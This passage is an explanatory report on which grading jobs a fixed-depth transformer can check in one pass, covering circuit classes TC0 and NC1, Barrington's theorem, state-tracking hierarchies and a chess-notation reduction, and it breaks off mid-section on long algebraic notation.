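# Which practical grading jobs are hard to check in one pass: chess records, rules, spreadsheets, code diffs, arithmetic and proofs

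## What makes a grading job hard for a grader that reads the input once?

A grading job is a yes-or-no question about a record and a claimed outcome, such as whether a chess move was legal after the forty moves before it, or whether a spreadsheet total is right. Companies and researchers give many such jobs to language models, and often ask for the verdict alone, with no working. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, partly explains which jobs suit that way of grading. The length of the record matters less than whether a grader can examine the entries side by side or has to take them in order.

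Two small jobs show the difference.

- The ticket log. Input: a help-desk log of n entries, each with a ticket number and a new status; one ticket number; and a claimed status. Output: yes if the latest entry for that ticket carries the claimed status, otherwise no.
- The rooms. Input: the starting arrangement of five people in five rooms; a list of n swaps, such as "the occupants of rooms 2 and 4 trade places"; and a claimed final arrangement. Output: yes if the swaps lead to that arrangement, otherwise no.

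A patient person with a pencil can easily do either job on a record of 1,000 entries, but the jobs differ when many people share the work. For the ticket log, each entry can have its own clerk, who checks that the entry names the right ticket, that it carries the claimed status, and that no later entry names the same ticket. If all three hold for any entry, the answer is yes. No clerk waits for another, so a log of a million entries takes no more rounds of work than a log of ten.

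The clerk who holds swap number 600 has a harder job, because who is in rooms 2 and 4 by then depends on the previous 599 swaps. The clerks can still save time by merging pairs of neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements of the five rooms, then merging those rearrangements in the same way. Ten rounds of merging reduce 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement. Two thousand swaps take eleven rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but nobody knows how to keep it fixed without an absurd number of clerks.

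### The single-pass grader

A single-pass grader is a model of fixed depth that reads the whole input and gives a verdict without writing reasoning or running code. The usual example is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer turns each piece of the input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the input gather information from one another at the same time. Designers set the number of layers, called the depth, when they build the model, so a longer input has more positions but goes through the same number of layers.

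The rooms are easy for a reader that goes down the list and keeps a note of who is where, because it only has to make 1,000 small updates, one after another. Recurrent neural networks work this way, but a grader that "reads once" may not. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that a single recurrent layer could learn to combine long sequences of rearrangements. They also proved that state-space models such as Mamba, which look recurrent and which many researchers expected to track state better than transformers, have much the same limit as transformers.

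The hardness results below don't apply to a grader that writes reasoning before its verdict, even if it uses the same model as a one-pass grader, or to a grader that runs code. Each word of reasoning becomes input to another pass, so longer reasoning allows more steps in sequence. A grader that runs code can use a loop to process the swaps.

### Six classes of problem

Theorists compare parallel methods using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in true-or-false values and pass the results forward. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a method for a whole problem is a family of circuits, one for each length n. A simple program must be able to write out the whole family, which rules out circuits with answers built into them.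 "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

Six classes matter here, and each contains the one before it.

- AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, with any number of inputs per gate. The ticket log belongs here. The clerks become gates, and the circuit needs roughly n² comparisons in a handful of layers.
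- TC0 is AC0 with added threshold gates, which test whether at least k inputs are true. Example: a log marks every press of a light switch, the light was off at the start, and someone claims that it is now on. Threshold gates count the presses, and a few more gates test whether the count is odd.
- NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of n. The rooms belong here, by the merging method above.
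- L contains the problems that a computer can solve in logarithmic memory, which amounts to a fixed number of counters or bookmarks into the input. Example: on a map where every street runs both ways, can one get from the station to the museum?
- NL allows the same memory plus guessing. The computer may guess each next turn, and the answer is yes if some run of guesses succeeds. Example: the same trip on a map of one-way streets.
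- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Example: given a pantry and a list of recipes of the form "A and B together make C", can a cook make Z?

Four of these examples are complete for their class, meaning that each belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Travel on one-way streets is complete for NL. Omer Reingold's 2008 algorithm established that travel on two-way streets is complete for L, as *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) recounts. The recipe problem is complete for P. The rooms problem is complete for NC1, by a 1989 theorem of David Barrington about S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five items.

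The light switch problem is known to separate the two smallest classes, AC0 and TC0. It requires deciding whether a count is odd, which theorists call parity, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that parity lies outside AC0. At any fixed depth, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute parity must grow as the exponential of a root of n, which is faster than any polynomial. Less is known from TC0 upward, and Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that even one problem in P lies outside TC0.

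A shallow check is a grading job in TC0. An NC1-hard job is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if the two classes differ.

### Why a transformer stays inside TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that fixed-depth, log-precision transformers can solve only problems in TC0. Log precision means that, on an input of n tokens (the word fragments a model reads), each number inside the model has about c log n bits for some constant c. This is a generous idealisation, since hardware uses a fixed number of bits. A fixed-precision model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, because each token's weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero.

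The bound follows from the operations in a single layer. Many of them involve only one or two numbers, for example a multiplication or an exponential. A number with c log n bits has only about n^c possible values, so a circuit can store all the answers in a polynomial-size table and look one up in constant depth. The only operation that combines the whole input is attention's weighted sum over all n positions. Adding n numbers requires counting bits and handling the carries, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. AND, OR and NOT gates can't do this in constant depth and polynomial size, because the last bit of a sum gives parity, which they can't compute within those limits. A layer therefore needs only constant depth, and a fixed stack of layers needs a larger constant depth.

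Under the theorem, no single-pass transformer gets a job outside TC0 right on all inputs. Every job inside TC0 has a threshold circuit that does it, but a particular trained model may still fail, and Merrill and colleagues saw transformers struggle on some state-tracking tasks easier than S5.

### Reductions and their direction

To show that a new grading job is hard, one translates every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new job. This translation is called a reduction. Suppose the new job is to check a story in which five people, each with a different coin, trade coins in pairs; Merrill and colleagues use a similar story as an example. Each room swap becomes a coin trade, so "the occupants of rooms 1 and 3 trade places" becomes "Alice and Carl trade coins", and the claim is translated the same way. A grader that never erred on coin stories could then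 grade every rooms problem correctly, so the coin stories are at least as hard to check as the rooms.

To show that a new grading job is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it. A translation in the other direction shows only that the new job is no harder than the problem it is translated into. For example, one can rewrite any ticket log as a short Python program that assigns statuses to variables. Checking what Python programs do is hard in general, but that doesn't make the ticket log any harder to check.

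The translation must also be simple, or it could solve the problem itself. For example, it could carry out all 1,000 swaps and then write a one-line ticket log with the same yes-or-no answer. Reducing the rooms to the ticket log this way would prove nothing about how hard ticket logs are to check. In the coin example, each line of output depends on only one line of input, so the translation can't do this.

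### Checking a final state against computing it

For the rooms, confirming an arrangement takes at least as much work as finding it, even though the grader is given the claimed answer.

Five people can occupy five rooms in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Suppose a constant-depth circuit in TC0 could check any claim about the final arrangement. We could run 120 copies of it in parallel on the same list of swaps, giving each copy a different arrangement to check. Exactly one copy would output yes, and one more layer of gates could output the arrangement that copy checked. The new circuit would be about 120 times as large as the checker and only slightly deeper, so it would still be in TC0, and it would compute the final arrangement from scratch. Therefore, if no TC0 circuit can compute the arrangement, none can check it. Conversely, anyone who can compute the arrangement can check a claim by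 comparing the two.

Checking a weaker claim is no easier, because 25 copies of a checker for claims about one person, such as "Dana is in room 3", are enough to recover the whole arrangement. This requires the checker to be reliable, and a high score on randomly chosen claims is no evidence that a grader followed the swaps. A grader that always answered no would be right about 119 of the 120 possible claims about the whole arrangement.

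The argument also covers records whose number of possible states grows as a polynomial in n. It fails when there are too many states to run a copy for each, as with fifty true-or-false variables, which have about 10^15 joint states. But if the checker accepts a claim about one variable at a time, fifty copies are enough. When claims can only be made about many items together, checking can be easier than finding the answer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. A grader can check a proposed list by looking up 44,850 pairs, all in parallel if necessary, but no known method of finding such a list is much better than trying one group after another.

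### Limits of a hardness result

The rooms are NC1-hard, but three conditions must hold before this means that a particular single-pass grader cannot do the job.

The result depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 a central open problem and notes that strong bounds are missing even for depth-three threshold circuits. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the question as open on 10 August 2026 and gives one reason for the difficulty. Many lower-bound proofs find an easily tested property that random functions have and functions in the weak class lack. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built functions inside TC0 that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test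 can tell from random ones, so under those assumptions proofs of this type cannot work against TC0.

The same entry shows how small the gap looks between the known lower bounds and one that would separate TC0 from NC1. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs n^(1+c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, with c about 2.41. At depth five the exponent is only about 1.012, and it approaches 1 as the depth grows. Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that TC0 and NC1 differ if evaluating Boolean formulas (an NC1-complete problem) takes n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, with the same ε above zero each time.

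Several lower bounds appeared in late 2026, but none closes this gap. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which imply that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant. As Computational Complexity explained, such arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and the theorem does not carry over even to its closest Boolean counterpart. OpenAI's proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions also applies only to arithmetic circuits.

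A third result does concern logic gates. According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a bound in OpenAI's matrix preprint for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains a duplicate. By their analysis, the proof shows that any Boolean circuit for this problem needs at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Independent specialists have not yet verified that part of the preprint. If it holds up, it is a large advance, because in October the best explicit bounds for general circuits were still 3.1n and, in a recent preprint, 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). But n(log n)^a falls short of n^(1+ε). Element distinctness is also in AC0, because a circuit can compare all pairs at once, so no bound on its circuit size could place it outside TC0. The conjecture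 therefore remains open as of early December 2026.

Conjectures of this kind had a mixed record that autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, on which hundreds of studies rely. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that the two computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review of both claims. But OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which makes many approximation problems provably as hard as theorists had suspected. Aaronson (2026) discussed the proof at length in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, as did earlier posts on the same blog. Neither result bears directly on TC0 and NC1, but they are a reason to keep "if TC0 and NC1 differ" attached to every hardness claim.

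The second condition is that hardness concerns the worst case. If a job is NC1-hard and the conjecture holds, every single-pass grader fails on some records, but it may still do well on the records people give it. For example, in an office where most staff move once a year, a grader can often find the last move that involved Dana and stop there.

For the rooms, however, hard records are common. Suppose each entry can be any of the 120 rearrangements. Any record can then be disguised as a random one: insert a random rearrangement after each entry, undo it just before the next, and merge these insertions into the entries around them. Every entry now looks uniformly random, and the final arrangement differs from the true one only by the last insertion, which is easy to reverse. If a grader could name the final arrangement for 90% of random records, one could use it to get almost any record right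 by disguising the record in several random ways and taking the most common answer. Good performance on random records would therefore be nearly as surprising as good performance on all records.

Finally, the result concerns inputs of unbounded length. It implies that a fixed model fails at some length, but not whether that length is fifty swaps or fifty million. The merging method needs ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, so a model that used two layers per round could in principle handle them with twenty layers, and every two layers added would double the number of swaps it could handle. Many language models have more than twenty layers. Experiments are needed to find out whether training ever leads a model to such a method, and at what length real graders begin to fail.

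## How can one tell whether a sequence of updates is hard to follow?

How hard a record is to follow depends largely on which changes its updates can produce when combined. The ticket log and the room example both have a starting state, a list of updates and a claim about the end, but their updates combine differently. Two entries for the same ticket have the same effect as the later one alone. Two room swaps usually produce a rearrangement that neither makes alone, and longer lists of swaps can produce all 120 rearrangements.

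### Updates that combine

An update is a rule that gives a new state for every possible old state. "The occupants of rooms 2 and 4 trade places" applies whoever is in the rooms, so a clerk can combine it with the next swap without knowing the arrangement at that point. The clerks could merge neighbouring pairs because changing how the entries are grouped does not change the result, although changing their order usually does.

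The updates that a record may contain, together with "no change" and every distinct change made by combining updates, form what algebraists call a monoid. The monoid for a light switch has two members, "no change" and "flip". For a ticket that is either open or closed, it has three members, "no change", "set to open" and "set to closed". For the rooms, it has 120.

The word problem for such a collection is to take a sequence of its updates, which algebraists call a word, and find the single update equal to applying them all in order. Applying that update to the starting state gives the final state, so we can check any claim about it. The merging method works for every finite collection, so all these word problems lie in NC1. For each job, we still need to determine whether its word problem lies in a lower class, TC0 or AC0.

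### Resets, counters and simple groups

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a chain of very simple parts can imitate any system with finitely many states. In the version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), each part reads the current entry and the states of the parts before it, but not those after it.

Each part is either a reset memory or a simple group. A reset memory holds a value until an entry overwrites it. A group is a collection of updates in which every update can be undone by an update in the collection, and a simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups. If order doesn't matter, a simple group is a counter that returns to zero after a prime number of steps, as a light switch does after two. The smallest simple group in which order matters has 60 members, which are the rearrangements of five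 items that an even number of swaps can produce.

For example, suppose a lamp is off at first. A switch flips it, a master button turns it off, and a log lists every use of either. The first part of the chain is a counter that flips with each use of the switch and that the master button doesn't affect. The second part is a memory that stores the counter's current value each time someone presses the master button. The lamp is on exactly when the counter and the memory differ.

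A grader can compute the counter's value at every entry in parallel by counting the flips up to that entry. It can then find the last press of the master button and look up the value stored there. Each part takes a fixed number of layers, and the number of parts depends on the lamp, not on the length of the log.

The theorem also guarantees that every simple group in the chain comes from the original collection of updates. If the updates only overwrite, the chain needs only memories. Knowing that a chain exists doesn't provide a way to find it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) compares the theorem to the existence of prime factorisations, which gives no method for finding the factors.

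### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts word problems into four levels by the parts their chains need, and matches each level with a kind of assignment in a computer program. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | Example | Parts needed | Class of the word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | flags that stay set once an entry sets them | AC0 |
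| Overwrite by value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | reset memories | AC0 |
| Change by self-reference | `x = x + 3` | memories and counters | TC0 |
| Swap or copy by reference | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | any, including groups in which order matters | NC1, and complete for it in the worst cases |

The paper's names for the levels are r-trivial, aperiodic, soluble and general finite. "Soluble" is another word for "solvable".

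The first two levels don't involve counting. At the first, a grader only has to check whether a certain kind of entry occurs anywhere. At the second, it has to find the latest such entry, as in the ticket log.

An example at the third level is a counter that returns to zero at p, where each entry adds a number from 0 to p − 1. The grader counts how many entries add 1, how many add 2, and so on. It takes the remainder when each count is divided by p, multiplies that remainder by the number added, sums the results and takes the remainder again. With p = 2 this is parity, so the third level goes beyond AC0.

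The paper builds these parts out of transformer layers, using one layer for a memory and eight for a counter. A chain of k parts, r of them counters, therefore needs k + 7r layers regardless of the record's length, which comes to nine layers for the lamp.

This construction uses an idealised transformer with log precision, in which each position attends equally to all the positions that score highest. If TC0 and NC1 differ, such a transformer can solve the word problem of a finite collection exactly when the collection is at the third level or below. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Nobody knows whether softmax transformers with log precision can solve the word problem for every collection at the third level.

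Transformers can solve fewer of these problems at lower precision. A softmax transformer that keeps a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention's sums cannot solve some problems even at the second level. Researchers use this restricted model to predict which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and still do on longer ones. In the paper's tests, frontier models did well at the first two levels but fell to chance on long inputs at the other two.

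The code examples are only a rough guide to the level. The line `x = table[x]` refers only to x and a fixed table, but if x has five possible values and each entry can use any rearrangement of them as its table, following x is as hard as following one person through the rooms. Updating a variable only from its own value keeps a record at the third level if the entries add or flip, but not if they can apply any rule.

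Some swaps are easier than the table suggests. The paper illustrates its top level with four named variables and a scratch variable, and performs each swap by copying values through the scratch variable. The first copy overwrites one of the five values, so at most four survive, and later copies can only rearrange or lose those. As shown below, rearranging four items is a shallow check, so this example belongs at the third level. So do the benchmark's top-level records with two or four variables, while those with eight or sixteen belong to an NC1-hard problem.

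### Barrington's theorem

Barrington (1986) proved in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that any NC1 circuit can be rewritten as a list of rearrangements of five items. The result was a surprise because Borodin and colleagues had conjectured that a device with a fixed number of internal states could not decide, in a polynomial number of steps, whether most of its inputs are true. Barrington pictured the device as a chimpanzee that knows a handful of symbols, cannot count, and sees one black or white square at a time. The theorem implies that the chimpanzee can find out whether most of the squares are black by following a polynomially long list of instructions.

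The proof uses 5-cycles, rearrangements that move all five people around a single loop. Let α be the 5-cycle (1 2 3 4 5), which moves people from room 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let β be (1 3 5 4 2), which moves people from room 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The table shows each person's path from their starting room when we apply α, apply β, undo α and undo β, in that order.

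| Starting room | After α | After β | After undoing α | After undoing β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

After all four steps, the person in room 1 ends in room 3, the person in 3 ends in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4, and 4 in 1, which is another 5-cycle, (1 3 2 5 4). Algebraists call this four-step combination the commutator of α and β. If order didn't matter, the steps would cancel and everyone would be back where they started.

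Suppose P and Q are two yes-or-no facts about an input. The sequence becomes an AND gate if the two α steps happen only when P is true and the two β steps happen only when Q is true. If P is false, only β and its undoing remain, so nobody moves. If Q is false, α and its undoing cancel in the same way. The five people end up somewhere new only if P and Q are both true.

A whole circuit needs gates that feed into other gates, and this takes three more steps.

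- Changing the 5-cycle. The next gate may need α where this one produces (1 3 2 5 4). All 5-cycles are the same loop with the rooms numbered differently, so renumbering the rooms in every instruction converts one into another without making the list longer.
- NOT. Take a list that performs the reverse of some 5-cycle when P is true and nothing otherwise, and build the 5-cycle itself into the last instruction. The two now cancel when P is true, and the 5-cycle remains when P is false.
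- OR. "P or Q" means the same as "not both not-P and not-Q", so AND and NOT are enough.

The depth of the circuit limits the length of the list. A circuit of depth 0 is a single input and needs one instruction. Each gate uses the lists for its two inputs twice each, once forwards and once to undo it, so each extra level of depth multiplies the length by at most four. A circuit of depth d therefore needs at most 4^d instructions. For a circuit in NC1, d is at most c log₂ n for some constant c, so the list has at most 4^(c log₂ n) = n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial. For example, testing whether 1,024 inputs are all true takes a circuit of depth 10 and up to 1,048,576 instructions.

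For a balanced formula of size s, this method produces roughly s² instructions. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, reduced the number to about s^1.81.

One can now convert a circuit and its input into a rooms record with the same answer. Each instruction reads one input value and becomes one rearrangement. These rearrangements are all even, so each takes zero, two or four swaps. Doing the same swap twice changes nothing, so the shorter ones can be padded to four. A grader that never made a mistake on rooms records could therefore evaluate any NC1 circuit. The merging method shows that the rooms problem is also in NC1, so it is NC1-complete.

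### Why four items are easier than five

Barrington's construction works at any depth because the commutator of two 5-cycles can itself be a 5-cycle. With four items, the commutators of the 24 rearrangements generate only 12 of them. The commutators of those 12 generate four, and the commutators of those four are all "no change", so an AND gate at the third level of nesting would always leave everything in place. A group like this, where repeatedly taking commutators ends with "no change" alone, is called solvable. The group for five items is not solvable, because taking commutators reduces its 120 rearrangements to 60 and then keeps generating the same 60.

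One construction fails for four items, but another might still work. Barrington also proved that the word problem of any solvable group can be solved with a fixed number of rounds of counting.

Three rooms are enough to show the method. Every rearrangement of them consists of an optional swap of rooms 1 and 2, followed by a rotation of 0, 1 or 2 places. Moving a rotation past a swap reverses its direction. So for each entry, the grader counts the swaps up to and including that entry, and treats the entry's rotation as negative if the count is odd. The grader then adds these signed rotations modulo 3. The final arrangement is this total rotation, followed by a swap if the record contains an odd number of swaps. For four items, the same idea takes four rounds of counting, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2, and each round uses the results of the earlier ones.

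An extension of the 5-cycle argument shows that every non-solvable group has an NC1-complete word problem. If entries can rearrange the items freely, a sequence therefore becomes hard to follow once there are five items rather than four, assuming as before that TC0 and NC1 differ. Five items can still be easy to follow if the moves are restricted. For example, if five people always move one room along together, only five arrangements are possible, and counting the moves modulo 5 gives the answer.

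### Shortcuts and walls

Liu and colleagues examined whether transformers can represent and learn the shallow solutions that many records allow in theory. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the record. Merging updates gives every system with finitely many states a shortcut of logarithmic depth. A solvable system with Q states has a shortcut whose depth is at most about Q² log Q for a record of any length, but its width can grow exponentially with Q. Systems that are not solvable have no constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width unless TC0 equals NC1. Five states are enough for such a system. The paper gives the minimum as 60, which is the number of updates in the group.

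One example is a walker on a line of n squares with a wall at each end. Each entry in the sequence is "left if possible" or "right if possible". A stock count that cannot fall below zero or rise above the shelf's capacity follows the same rule. Adding up the moves can give the wrong answer, because a move into a wall has no effect, and whether the walker is at a wall depends on the earlier moves.

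A grader that reads the record in parallel can still work out when the walker is at a wall. If it counts from any entry, the walker must be at the right wall when right moves first outnumber left moves by n − 1, wherever the walker began. The same holds for left moves and the left wall. The grader can test every starting entry at once, find the last such moment, and add up the moves after it to get the final square, since none of those moves runs into a wall. To guarantee that such a moment exists, the grader can add n − 1 left moves to the front of the record, followed by enough right moves to reach the starting square.

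Liu and colleagues built a detector for the nearest wall into a two-layer transformer, for any n and any length of record. Their construction takes the maximum of several values, an operation that standard transformers lack. Without it, the model needs either a width exponential in n or a depth that grows with log n. Some attention heads in their trained models picked out the most recent contact with a wall.

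The training experiments covered 19 update systems, using random records of 100 entries and models of up to 16 layers. For every finite system, including all rearrangements of five items, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right. This is compatible with the hardness result because seven rounds of merging are enough to combine 100 updates.

But the shortcuts were brittle. The light-switch models trained on records in which half the entries were flips. They made more errors as that proportion changed, probably because they counted the flips and had rarely seen the new totals in training. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on records longer than the training ones. A recurrent network handled both changes perfectly.

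### When the number of items grows

So far the number of items has been fixed, but a record of n rearrangements could also involve n people in n rooms. Cook and McKenzie (1987) proved in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space* that finding the combined rearrangement is then complete for L. The difficulty comes from the number of rearrangements, since combining two rearrangements of n items is in NC1 if the answer only has to list where each item goes.

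The problem is in L because one can follow one person by remembering two numbers, the person's current room and the current place in the list. To show that it is also hard for L, Cook and McKenzie start from a map of arrows where each point has at most one outgoing arrow and no path loops back. They ask whether the path from point u reaches point v. Any computation in logarithmic memory has this form, because each state of the machine leads to exactly one next state.

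The first step is to delete any arrow out of v and ignore the direction of the rest. This leaves one or more trees, and the question becomes whether u and v are in the same tree. The next step is to label both ends of every edge and define two rearrangements of the labels. One moves each label to the next edge around the same point, and the other swaps the two labels on each edge. Alternating the two carries a label all the way around its own tree and never into another. So u and v are in the same tree exactly when repeating this pair of moves some number of times takes a label at u to a label at v.

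Immerman and Landau's *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication* puts these results in one series. Combining rearrangements of five items is complete for NC1, and combining rearrangements of n items is complete for L. Combining n-by-n tables of true-or-false values is complete for NL. Such a table shows which states can lead to which others, so it suits records that leave the outcome open, such as "the parcel went from depot 3 to depot 5 or depot 8". These results hold even for reductions in which each output bit depends on at most one input bit, so the reduction cannot solve the problem itself.

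The branching programs of Barrington's thesis show the same change. With a fixed number of states they solve exactly the problems in NC1, and with no limit except polynomial size they solve exactly those in L, as UMass Amherst's *Lecture 17* proves. An L-hard job lies outside TC0 if TC0 and L differ, which is a weaker assumption than TC0 and NC1 differing, because L contains NC1.

Some records get no harder to follow as the number of items grows. A ticket log can cover a million tickets and stay in AC0, because each entry names its ticket and gives the new status outright. Copying by reference can make a record hard to follow even when no variable changes after it is set. In a program made of lines such as `let b = a`, each line sets a new variable, but finding the last variable's value may require following a long chain of copies back to its source, which is the arrow problem again.

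### Five questions for classifying a job

1. What does the claim ask about, and what must a reader remember to answer it? List the possible states, and leave out anything that cannot affect the claim.
2. Does every relevant entry name the item it changes and give the new value outright? If so, the grader only has to find the latest entry, and the job is in AC0.
3. If new values depend on old ones, is a fixed number of rounds of counting enough? It is for increments, flips, rotations and rearrangements of up to four items, even if some entries also reset values. The job is then in TC0.
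4. Can the permitted entries, repeated in any order, produce every even rearrangement of some five items? If so, the job is NC1-hard. For swaps there is a quick test: draw a line between two places whenever an entry may swap their contents, and see whether the lines connect at least five places. In a corridor of five rooms, swaps between neighbours are enough.
5. Does the number of items grow with the record? If the entries can rearrange all the items freely, or copy values between any of them by reference, the job is L-hard. If entries can also leave several outcomes open, it may be NL-hard.

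The wording of a record can change the answers. Suppose a ward with five patients and six beds keeps a log of bed moves. If an entry reads "Dana moves to bed 4", it names the patient, so the latest entry about Dana shows where Dana is, and by the second question, the job is in AC0. If entries name only the beds, as in "The patient in bed 2 moves to bed 4", three of them can swap two patients using the empty bed. Any rooms record can therefore be rewritten as such a log, so checking the log is NC1-hard.

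### Two common errors

One mistake is to do the reduction in the wrong direction. By Barrington's theorem, one can rewrite every problem in NC1 as a rooms record, including easy ones such as the light switch, so rewriting a new job as a rooms record does not show that the job is hard.

The other error is to use swaps that the real record never contains. A hardness proof has to build its rearrangements from entries that the rules allow, which for a chess record means legal moves. Suppose five nurses trade shifts, but the three on days trade only among themselves, as do the two on nights. Only 12 arrangements are possible, and the job is a shallow check. If any two nurses may trade, but each pair only once, the record can never have more than ten trades, so it can't contain a long list of swaps.

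## Is it hard to check a chess move after a long game?

How hard it is to check a chess move after a long game depends on the notation. If each entry gives only the square a piece left and the square it reached, checking the move is NC1-hard. If each entry also names the piece, a shallow check is enough, even though the rules and the games are the same.

### Four ways to write a game

Chess players letter the columns of the board a to h and number the rows 1 to 8, so White's king starts on e1 and Black's on e8. A half-move is one player's turn. The table shows the same three half-moves in four notations. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses this opening to illustrate three of the notations. The long form comes from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021).

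| Notation | The opening | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target (UCI) | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 | which piece moved |
| Standard | e4 e5 Nf3 | usually, where the piece came from |
| Long | Pe2e4 Pe7e5 Ng1f3 | nothing needed to update the board |
| Full position (FEN) | rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2 | how the game got there |

In standard chess notation, "Nf3" means "the knight that can reach f3", so a reader needs the position to find where that knight started. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses the notation of UCI, the Universal Chess Interface that chess programs use to communicate, because an entry identifies the move without the board. The UCI entry "g1f3" gives both squares, but a reader still needs the position to know that the piece is a knight. Long notation gives the piece and both squares, and the version in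 *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) also names any captured piece.

A position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) lists the contents of every square, the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, and two move counters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that it doesn't include the game's history. A grader who has the position just before a move can check that move with a fixed amount of work, because the board always has 64 squares. The hard part is working out the position from the earlier moves.

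### Five rooms on Black's back row

Merrill and colleagues proved that this step is NC1-complete for UCI records. In their version, the input is a starting board and a list of moves, and the output is the final board, or an error value if any move was illegal. They ignore draws. The job is in NC1 because a board of fixed size has finitely many states, so the merging method works. They prove that it is NC1-hard by translating the rooms problem into chess.

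Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These five squares stand for the rooms, the rook for the person we need to locate, and the queens for the other four people. Rows 6 and 7 are empty. White needs a harmless move to make while Black rearranges these pieces. For example, White's king can move back and forth between a1 and b1, behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2 that block every line of attack. Black's king stays on h8.

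Twelve half-moves then swap the pieces on a8 and c8.

| Black's move | White's reply | Piece from a8 is now on | Piece from c8 is now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a8a7 | a1b1 | a7 | c8 |
| c8c6 | b1a1 | a7 | c6 |
| a7c7 | a1b1 | c7 | c6 |
| c6a6 | b1a1 | c7 | a6 |
| c7c8 | a1b1 | c8 | a6 |
| a6a8 | b1a1 | c8 | a8 |

Each of Black's six moves runs along a row or a column, so either a rook or a queen can make it. The twelve half-moves are therefore legal whichever pieces stand on the two squares, and their UCI notation is the same in every case.

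The same pattern swaps any two of the five squares. Replacing each swap in a rooms record with its twelve half-moves turns the record into a chess game, without anyone having to work out who is where, so 1,000 swaps become 12,000 half-moves. At the end, the rook is on a8 exactly when the person who began in room 1 is back in room 1. The queens look alike, so the board doesn't show where each of the other four people is, but a question about one person is already as hard as a question about all five. Merrill and colleagues add that normal play can reach their starting board, so the game could also begin from the usual opening position, with a fixed series of moves leading to that board.

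### From the final board to a legal move

This result concerns the final board. A grader who rules only on the last move seems to have less to do, especially if all the earlier moves are guaranteed to be legal. The extension to legality below is our own derivation, not a published result.

After the swaps, the record has one more entry for Black, "a8b7", a diagonal step to an empty square that a queen may make but a rook may not. White has no piece that could attack Black's king, so the move is illegal exactly when the rook is on a8, meaning the person from room 1 is back in room 1. A grader that always judged legality correctly could answer every such rooms question by reversing its verdict. So, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no single-pass grader can judge the last move correctly in all UCI records, even with the guarantee.

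UCI still makes much of the board easy to recover. Leaving aside en passant, the latest entry that touched a square shows whether the square is occupied, and whose turn it was shows which side occupies it. But the entry may not show the kind of piece. "g1f3" moves whatever was on g1 to f3, so identifying the piece on f3 can require tracing its moves back to the start of the game.

### Why naming the piece makes the check shallow

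Long notation breaks that chain. The argument is again this report's own, and it treats each square like a ticket in the ticket log.

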